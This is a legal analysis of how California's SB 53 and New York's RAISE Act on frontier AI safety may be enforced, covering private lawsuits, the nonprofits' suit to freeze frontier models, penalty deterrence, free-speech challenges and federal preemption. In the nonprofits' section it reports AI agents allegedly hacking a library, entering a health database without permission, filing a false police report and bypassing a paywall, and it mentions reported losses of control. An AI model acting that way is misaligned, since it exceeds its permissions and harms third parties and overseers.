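A plaintiff might also try to use the violation of SB 53 itself to prove negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. The victims of a catastrophe would probably qualify, but the patient in the example might not, because SB 53 is aimed at much larger incidents.

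A developer that followed its framework could still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. That reasoning applies even more easily to rules a company wrote for itself.

Many people who lose money in an AI incident would recover nothing. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not sue for negligence over lost income alone. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would have a much better claim than customers who lost only a few days' work.

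### Misrepresentation

A person who relied on a false statement and lost money can sue for misrepresentation. In California, the developer can be liable even if it didn't know the statement was false, as long as it had no reasonable grounds for believing it. For careless misstatements, New York usually requires a special relationship between the parties, and a developer does not have one with everyone who visits its website. Without one, the plaintiff has to prove fraud.

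The statement generally has to concern a fact, such as "Outside biologists tested this model." "Outside biologists will test every model" is a promise, and breaking it is fraud only if the developer never intended to keep it. The attorney general can enforce the adherence duty when a developer breaks such a promise, but a private plaintiff would have to prove that the developer didn't intend to keep it when it published the framework.

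The reliance requirement would defeat most claims, because victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus will rarely have read the developer's framework. California makes an exception for physical injury. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for an administrator despite complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and he allegedly molested a student. The California Supreme Court let the student sue the officials, although she had never seen the references, because the new school had relied on them. If a water company relied on a false safety claim when it connected a model to its pumps, people who fell ill as a result could make a similar argument.

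### Investors

Private parties can recover the most money under securities law, and their suits can succeed where a government suit fails. In 2022, SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle an investor suit over statements that included its Security Statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued over some of the same statements and dropped its case without collecting anything.

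Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent or recklessness, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. For widely traded shares, such as Alphabet's and Meta's, courts presume reliance on the theory that the market price reflects public information. Investors who bought shares privately would have to show that the framework influenced them personally.

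Investors need to prove less when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, a company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and buyers usually do not have to prove reliance. The federal safe harbour for forecasts also does not cover initial public offerings.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and expected trading to begin on 19 November. If the shares sold at $78 and later fell to $70, buyers would lose $6.6 billion. Anthropic would owe that much only if its registration statement contained a material falsehood, every buyer could still claim, and the company could not show that something else had caused the fall. Even a small fraction of that sum would far exceed the penalties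 in either AI law.

Investors can sue only over false statements that affect the value of their shares. A lie about a biology test might not affect the share price until a customer, regulator or journalist discovered it.

### The nonprofits' suit against five AI companies

Four nonprofits filed the first large private suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued the companies behind five of the largest AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX Super Intelligence entities. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

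Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites only the UCL in its caption. The five practices it calls unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), are:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves;
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence;
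- releasing advanced models despite the risk of a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into outsiders' computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also say that these practices are a public nuisance. Under section 3493 of California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them a special injury. The nonprofits are trying to avoid that requirement by bringing the claim under the UCL, and the defendants will probably argue that *Zhang* does not allow this.

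**Standing.** The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They did not buy anything in reliance on a framework. In the leading case, *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that this was a loss of money or property. But an organization must have been pursuing an existing mission, and it cannot count spending on preparation for the lawsuit.

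EconoTimes names Irreplaceable as a plaintiff that moved resources from other work. An organisation founded to campaign about AI would find it harder to show that it had done so, since responding to AI risks is its ordinary work. The defendants could also argue that the plaintiffs spent the money because of the general state of the industry rather than any single company's conduct. The case could proceed if just one plaintiff had standing.

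The plaintiffs describe incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, entered an Australian government health database without permission, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also rely on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in its November share filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

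In their complaint, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of having "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. A frontier AI framework is supposed to be such a plan, and all five developers publish safety policies. The frameworks may therefore be more useful to the defence. The plaintiffs do not need to show that a company lied or broke a promise, and their case is stronger if the executives' warnings are true.

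**SB 53.** Press accounts of the complaint do not mention the act by name. But Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs invoke a California public policy of promoting safe frontier AI development, and SB 53 is the most obvious source of such a policy. Some California courts require a plaintiff who calls a practice "unfair" to connect it to a policy in a specific statute, so the act could matter even if nobody alleges that a company violated it. The weakness of this argument is that SB 53 promotes safety through published plans and reports, and it lets a developer release a dangerous model. Athrappully also reports that the plaintiffs cite a California law that stops developers from defending themselves by blaming an AI system's autonomous conduct.

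The plaintiffs want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best system on the day of filing, and another barring them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on such systems. They are not seeking damages. Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

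Even a judge who accepted the plaintiffs' account might refuse to order a freeze. California courts can decline to issue a UCL order that would require them to make complex policy decisions or take on a regulator's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a refusal to decide whether nursing homes had enough staff. Here a judge would have to decide which new systems were "more capable" and supervise five companies indefinitely. The plaintiffs' best reply is that no regulator has the power to do this work, so the court would not be displacing one.

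Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. It also notes a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The two suits do not conflict in law, because obeying a court order is not an agreement with rivals.

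### Do private suits undermine public enforcement?

Companies have a reasonable objection to private suits. Legislators in both states put one elected official, the attorney general, in charge of enforcing the main penalties, capped those penalties, and tied them to severity. An attorney general can ignore a trivial lapse, but a private lawyer might sue over it in the hope of a settlement or fee award. If every customer could sue over a missed test, the caps and the attorney general's discretion would do much less to limit companies' liability.

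The usual reply is that legislators expressly preserved other laws. That fully answers the objection for negligence, fraud and securities claims, which existed long before either act and have their own elements. A victim who uses a framework to prove carelessness is not enforcing the framework, just as a driver who uses a trucking company's manual to prove its carelessness is not enforcing the manual.

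The reply is weaker for claims that borrow SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law, because the SB 53 violation is the only wrong alleged. Preserving "existing" remedies does not settle whether a plaintiff can use an old remedy to enforce a new duty. Allowing these claims is still the better reading, because California's legislators could have added the California Consumer Privacy Act's sentence barring such claims, and the requirement of lost money already excludes most opportunistic plaintiffs. In New York, the objection should succeed against any private claim based only on a broken framework.

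Private suits also give developers some reason to promise less. In California, a promise that goes beyond what other companies do can become evidence of negligence, though *Gilson* largely removes that risk in New York. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using a precaution that a company adopted after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. This would protect a developer that tightened its framework after an attack, but not one that had written the strict rule beforehand.

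A thin framework would not protect a developer from every private claim. A jury might see a vague plan for a known danger as evidence of carelessness, and investors can sue over statements made anywhere. The nonprofits could have brought the same case against a company that had made no promises. Their suit is more likely to make executives cautious about predicting disaster in interviews than to make developers write thinner frameworks. Even so, a company selling shares cannot safely leave a known risk out of its registration statement.

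## Do the penalties deter, and do they make developers say less?

Economists usually study deterrence by comparing what an offence is worth to the offender with what it is likely to cost. Gary Becker applied this method to crime in 1968, and it works for false safety statements too. A company that cares only about money gains from a false statement if

*G* > (*p* × *n* × *F*) + (*q* × *R*)

Here *G* is the gain from the statement, *p* is the chance that the state finds out, sues and wins, *n* is the number of violations the court counts, and *F* is the average penalty for each. The last two terms cover costs outside the statute: *q* is the chance that the falsehood comes out at all, and *R* is what exposure would cost the company in lost customers, lawsuits and so on.

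### Running the numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's model fails a biology test, and fixing the problem would delay the release by four weeks, at a cost of $10 million in profit a week. If the developer falsely reports that the model passed, it gains $40 million. If the attorney general has a 20% chance of finding out and then a 50% chance of suing and winning, *p* is 10%. If the court counts one violation and imposes SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is 1/400 of the gain. Even if the state were certain to win, the developer would come out $39 million ahead.

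A million dollars is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer becomes large enough to face a penalty, or about 17 hours of revenue for a company of that size. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unaudited annual pace is roughly right, OpenAI takes in $1 million every seven or eight minutes.

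Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a developer whose model caused harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $100 million.

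Raising SB 53's maximum penalty to the $10 million in the July 2025 draft would bring the expected penalty in the example to only $1 million. The number of violations matters more because neither law limits it. The table assumes that the developer breaks both states' laws after New York's takes effect, that each court imposes the maximum, and that New York's court imposes $3 million for every violation after the first.

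| What a court counts | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum | Expected total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in one system card | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| The same sentence in five models' system cards | 5 | $5 million | $13 million | $1.8 million |
| Each day the sentence stays online, for 30 days | 30 | $30 million | $88 million | $11.8 million |
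| Each day, for a year | 365 | $365 million | $1,093 million | $145.8 million |

Only in the last row does the expected penalty exceed the $40 million gain.

### What counts as one violation?

Courts have had to decide how to count violations under California's UCL, which does not define a violation either. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an estate agent had placed misleading newspaper advertisements on eight occasions. The appeals court counted at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. It refused to count every copy sold, because one advertisement in the *Los Angeles Times* could then have cost him more than $2.5 billion. It also refused to limit the state to one violation per edition.

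Later courts counted more violations when a defendant had chosen its audience. In *People v. Morse* (1993), a lawyer mailed misleading offers to homeowners, and the court counted every letter as a violation. The court in the Johnson & Johnson pelvic mesh case followed the same reasoning, because the company had aimed its brochures and instructions at particular doctors and patients. It rejected the company's proposal to count by the day. But it struck about $42 million in penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said.

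Johnson & Johnson also argued that the remaining $302 million was an excessive fine. The court disagreed, partly because the amount was less than 0.5% of the company's $70.4 billion net worth. The U.S. Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, which made the penalty final, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. The UCL's ceiling is $2,500 per violation, 1/400 of SB 53's. To collect $302 million under SB 53, the state would need about 300 violations, each penalized at the maximum.

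A court applying SB 53 would probably treat each publication as a separate violation, because the act bans *making* a false statement. If a developer copies a false sentence into five system cards, it has made five statements about five models. If it repeats the sentence in a blog post and a legislative hearing, it has probably made two more. In support of Johnson & Johnson, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that several communications about one product can together form a single advertisement. The developer could borrow that argument, which would fit a system card and a launch announcement published on the same morning better than statements made months apart.

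Counting violations by the day is harder to justify. New York's legislators set a daily charge for missing or false disclosure statements but not for false statements about risk, which suggests that they did not intend one there. Counting a violation for each reader is even harder to justify, because a system card on a public website resembles the newspaper advertisement in *Olson* more than the letters in *Morse*. At $1 million per reader, one false sentence read by a thousand people would bring a $1 billion penalty. The first two rows of the table are therefore the most realistic, and in both of them lying is profitable despite the penalty.

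The number of violations could rise faster for broken promises. If each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California had broken a definite promise in its framework, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be at least $80 million. Under the UCL, the maximum for 80 violations by each of two defendants would be $400,000. But a court might treat 80 lapses with one cause as a single failure to comply, and the state has not accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

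Business groups complained that the penalty was too high. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A court can address the objection to the fine by setting a small penalty for a small error. A correction period would help honest companies, but it would also let a dishonest one keep a false claim online until the state noticed, then correct it and pay nothing.

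### Costs outside the statute

The penalty is only part of what a company risks. California is seeking court orders and surrendered profits from OpenAI that could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. Customers may cancel contracts, and investors can sue, as SolarWinds' investors did before settling for $26 million. A lawsuit also lets the state examine a company's records, where it may find other false statements.

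A public accusation does damage before any court rules. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, he blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Recruits, customers and officials can read that accusation even if he loses.

The company bears these costs if the lie is exposed, even if no court rules against it. In the example, the chance of exposure is at least 20%, since the attorney general could find out about the lie and still lose in court. If exposure would cost the company $500 million in lost business, the expected loss is at least $100 million, and lying is no longer profitable.

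It is doubtful that a false safety claim would cost that much. Most of what Boeing, Cruise and Volkswagen lost was because of what their products did. A customer who chose a model for its coding ability may not leave over a misreported biology test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* found little sign of common market pressure for openness, and reports that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how far it chooses to make transparency a priority, not on industry-wide incentives.

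The people within a company also have different incentives. A manager who approves a false result may earn a bonus for an on-time release and have left by the time the state sues, and SB 53 does not penalise her. But many safety staff would refuse to sign a false report whatever the penalty, and they can cite the law if a colleague asks them to sign one.

### Does the ban reward silence?

Critics of the misstatement clause worry that lawyers will advise executives to stop discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, since no law requires them to speak there and saying nothing avoids making a false statement. The public would then hear less from the people who know most about the danger.

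A penalty too small to stop lies can still discourage candour, because a company may gain much less from candour than from a lie. A lie that speeds up a release may be worth $40 million, while a chief executive's frank remark on a podcast may be worth nothing to the company. An expected penalty of $100,000 won't prevent the lie, but it could be enough to make the company cancel the podcast appearance.

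Developers have to say something in the documents the laws require, though they can keep it vague. The risk that they will say nothing is greatest for voluntary statements, including research on their own models' misbehaviour, safety policies that go beyond what the laws require, and comments to journalists.

Supporters of the law can answer that the good-faith exemption protects candour. An executive who mistakenly warns that a model might help terrorists has not broken the law if she was honest and had reasonable grounds. A company can safely say "We don't know whether our safeguards would stop an expert" if that is true. An attorney general is also much more likely to sue over false reassurance than over an exaggerated warning, so a cautious lawyer should cut the reassurances first. The public would lose little if companies stopped making unsupported claims that they are safe.

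This answer is good but incomplete. The developer probably has to prove that it qualifies for the exemption, perhaps after the state has spent months reviewing its records, and some lawyers will prefer to avoid that dispute. More importantly, the exemption covers only statements, so it protects a company that speaks frankly about danger but not one that makes a precise promise and falls short of it.

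Candid disclosures can also be used against developers under other laws. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's UCL complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about its monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Repealing SB 53's ban would not remove that risk.

### Have developers said less since January 2026?

The evidence cannot settle this question, because most of the systematic studies describe documents from before SB 53 took effect. Those documents were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18% and the best score, Anthropic's, was 34%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised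 far more by adopting practices from each other's frameworks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

Openness was also falling before the law took effect. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an annual index of AI companies' transparency dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed the criteria, so the scores are not strictly comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies only 32% for disclosing risks. Three companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. If scores fall again in 2026, the earlier decline could be continuing regardless of the law.

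Companies' scores depend a good deal on what is measured. In the same month that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI about 80%. It measured whether the documents published with models covered a list of topics, not how much the companies had committed to do. It still found the largest gaps in safety subjects, especially deceptive behaviour by models.

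Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) comes closer to measuring change by tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general subject counts as identifying a change. They left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the improvements. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, but no second person coded the changes independently. The totals also combine revisions from different years, so they do not isolate the effect of SB 53.

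Anthropic's legal framework should be one of the best places to look for weakened promises, because the company wrote it for SB 53. Zhu reports that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Outsiders can read the company's description of the changes but cannot check whether the promises became weaker.

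AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and offers a rough comparison. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a short document with lines like "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, while Anthropic's was the most detailed. AB 2013 has no misstatement penalty like SB 53's, so companies evidently write vague disclosures even without one. A legal duty to describe something, with no required level of detail, may be enough to produce them.

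Companies' publications since January give mixed evidence on whether the penalties make developers say less. OpenAI has disclosed weaknesses in its tests and monitoring, and Anthropic's chief executive has kept warning about catastrophe. But OpenAI promises less in its legal framework than in its voluntary one, and critics say Anthropic does too. This is what we would expect if the exemption protected frank statements but not precise promises. However, two companies are too few to establish the pattern, and OpenAI made its October disclosure after California had subpoenaed the company.

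Disclosure scores alone cannot show whether companies are lying. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose about their models after release, warns that a low score reflects missing public information and is not evidence of misconduct or an intent to deceive. A high score does not prove honesty either, because a company can publish a detailed but false system card.

A better study would score the same companies' documents on fixed criteria before and after January 2026. It would separate required disclosures from voluntary ones, and compare large developers with the smaller ones that face the same ban without a penalty. If only the large developers' voluntary statements became rarer or vaguer, the penalty would be the most likely cause. But few companies train frontier models, so even this study would cover only a handful of them.

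## Could free-speech law or federal preemption end these cases?

A developer accused under SB 53 or the RAISE Act could argue that the state law violates the First Amendment or that federal law preempts (overrides) it. The free-speech argument is weak against the ban on false statements to customers but stronger against the duty to publish views about risk. Preemption would probably require an act of Congress, and the leading bill had not passed by early December 2026.

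### False statements and commercial speech

The U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that the First Amendment protects commercial speech, such as advertising, less than political speech, and does not protect misleading commercial speech at all. If a developer falsely tells customers that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a state can penalise the developer without proving intent to deceive.

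It is harder to determine which safety statements are commercial. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike had responded to accusations about working conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university officials. The California Supreme Court treated these as commercial speech because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it.

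Under the *Nike* test, a system card for a model on sale is almost certainly commercial speech. The assurances about testing at issue in California's suit against OpenAI probably are too, although OpenAI could argue that it wrote some of them for researchers and officials.

An executive's testimony about whether AI could cause a catastrophe resembles political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. States can still punish fraud. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for misleading donors, partly because the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and intended to mislead.

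The misstatement clause requires neither showing. A court might therefore apply it to interviews and testimony only if the state proves that the speaker knew the statement was false. The good-faith exemption reduces the problem, but the developer probably has to prove that it qualifies, and courts are wary of making speakers on public issues prove their innocence.

Free-speech law may also make it harder to punish false statements when the science is disputed. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a company that made a drug for premature babies' lungs sued over a journal article that found lower death rates with a rival drug. The federal appeals court for New York held that false-advertising law could not punish a scientific conclusion on an unsettled question if the underlying data were not fabricated. A developer could make the same argument if it had reported its biology tests accurately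 and concluded that its model gave novices little help, but not if it had invented a result or hidden a test that pointed the other way. A court might also give a company less latitude in a system card than in a peer-reviewed article, because the card helps to sell its product.

### The duty to publish

A law that makes people speak usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. It must serve a compelling public interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs, because a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. The required disclosure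 must be reasonably related to a legitimate public interest, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

The Court limited the *Zauderer* exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California requirement that pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The information was accurate but controversial. Scientific disagreement can also take a disclosure outside the exception. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators did not think it caused cancer.

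Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are the biggest threat to the publication duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged California's AB 587, which required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about them. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company give its views on politically contentious subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the disputed provisions and to pay about $345,000 towards X's legal fees.

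In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court considered a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. It also applied strict scrutiny there, because the businesses had to state opinions about harm. The assessments were confidential and went to the attorney general on request, so collecting risk assessments privately would not necessarily protect California's or New York's law from strict scrutiny.

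California had more success defending AB 2013, its law on training-data summaries. Elon Musk's xAI sued at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that the law required xAI to disclose information about its data sets, not its opinions of them, and that consumers could use the information to judge a model. He also found that xAI had not described its supposed trade secrets specifically enough. The ruling was preliminary, and other courts do not have to follow it.

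SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to disclose both facts and judgments. Release dates, supported languages, intended uses and the results of completed tests are plain facts, and the state would rely on *Zauderer* and the xAI ruling to defend the duties to disclose them. The duties to set thresholds for catastrophic capability and to assess the risk are closer to those in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, because developers have to make judgments on a subject that divides experts and politicians. New York's requirement to describe how the developer "handles" each topic may be slightly safer than California's "approaches", because it more clearly covers facts about current practice.

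The states have some good replies. AB 587 concerned how companies treat other people's lawful speech, while the AI laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of a company's own product. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Neither state dictates a developer's conclusions, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so in its framework. Letting companies write thin frameworks weakens these laws as safety measures but makes them easier to defend as disclosure rules.

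A developer would answer that the state could protect the public more directly by testing models itself. Officials could reply that they cannot test a model they do not have, or one that a company uses only internally. A court would probably uphold the duty to publish the frameworks if it treated them as commercial speech, but the result would be uncertain under strict scrutiny.

Ending the duty to publish would not end every case. AB 587 penalized misrepresentations only in the reports it required, so the penalty had nothing to apply to once the reports were gone. SB 53's misstatement clause covers any statement about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones. The adherence duty regulates conduct, and a court could strike the word "publish" while still requiring a developer to write a framework and follow it. An attorney general would then need a subpoena to find out what the developer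 had promised.

### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A president can order federal agencies to act, but such an order is not a statute. An agency's regulations can override state law, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme's money and directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 still took effect on 1 January.

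The administration has since had more success through pressure than through the courts. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

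Colorado's broader AI law faced suits from xAI and the Justice Department, and the state replaced it in May with a weaker law before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement also would not bind a court. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year mentions no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

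A federal suit against SB 53 would need a better legal basis than the order. The task force could make the free-speech argument or claim that SB 53 unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The commerce claim would be difficult after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms. Like those rules, SB 53 does not favour in-state businesses over others.

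### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress could override both laws, but it has repeatedly declined to pass broad preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed putting a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office.

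The current proposal began as a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced H.R. 9925, whose preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

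The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of this provision.

The text is less clear than the summary. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new", but that reading would leave the preemption clause with little effect on the laws it was written to displace. Otherwise, the preemption clause clearly covers the publication and incident-reporting duties. It probably covers the misstatement clause too, because a ban on false disclosures is an obligation about disclosure.

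The adherence duty has a better chance of surviving preemption, because following a framework is not disclosing information, undergoing an audit or reporting an incident. A developer would argue that the duty cannot be separated from the framework the state made it publish. California could answer that the federal bill would itself require a published framework, so there would still be a text to enforce. SB 53's whistleblower protections also fall outside the three areas, and the federal bill contains none of its own.

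The bill would replace the state rule on false statements with a different one:

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Statements in a transparency report, on any subject the report must cover |
| State of mind | No need to prove knowledge; good-faith exemption | The developer must have acted knowingly; good-faith exemption |
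| Materiality | Required | Not mentioned |
| Who can owe a penalty | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York | $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |
| Court orders | None in the penalty section | Yes |
| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | The U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports |

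The federal rule would cover a small start-up that lies about biological weapons in its transparency report, which neither state can now penalise under these laws. It would not cover the executive who tells a hearing that a model could not help make a nerve agent, because her statement is not in a transparency report. Counting penalties by the day could also make them much larger if leaving a false sentence online is a continuing violation, though a developer would argue that it made the statement only once.

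The bill would itself require developers to follow their frameworks, and it would leave them less freedom over what they promise. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Attorneys general Rob Bonta and Letitia James could enforce the federal rules by opting in, but they would lose control of their cases. If the U.S. attorney general had already sued over a violation, a state could not sue the same developer over it. If the state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case while the federal suit continued. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could use this to take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply.

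The act could leave another gap because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework. Until then, states probably could not enforce their framework duties, and no federal framework duty would apply. The clause bars states from enforcing their laws as well as adopting them, so it might also stop a state from suing over a false statement made before the act passed.

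### A federal floor

The version of the bill that Congress considers in 2027 will probably be different. The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it must be reintroduced if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Trahan is reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte.

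Trahan's 19 November summary describes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a federal ceiling on state protections.

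If federal law set a floor that allowed more protective state laws, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 is stricter than the July bill on false statements outside transparency reports but weaker on audits. California's misstatement clause would survive if a court compared the laws provision by provision, but a court that compared them as a whole could find all of SB 53 preempted.

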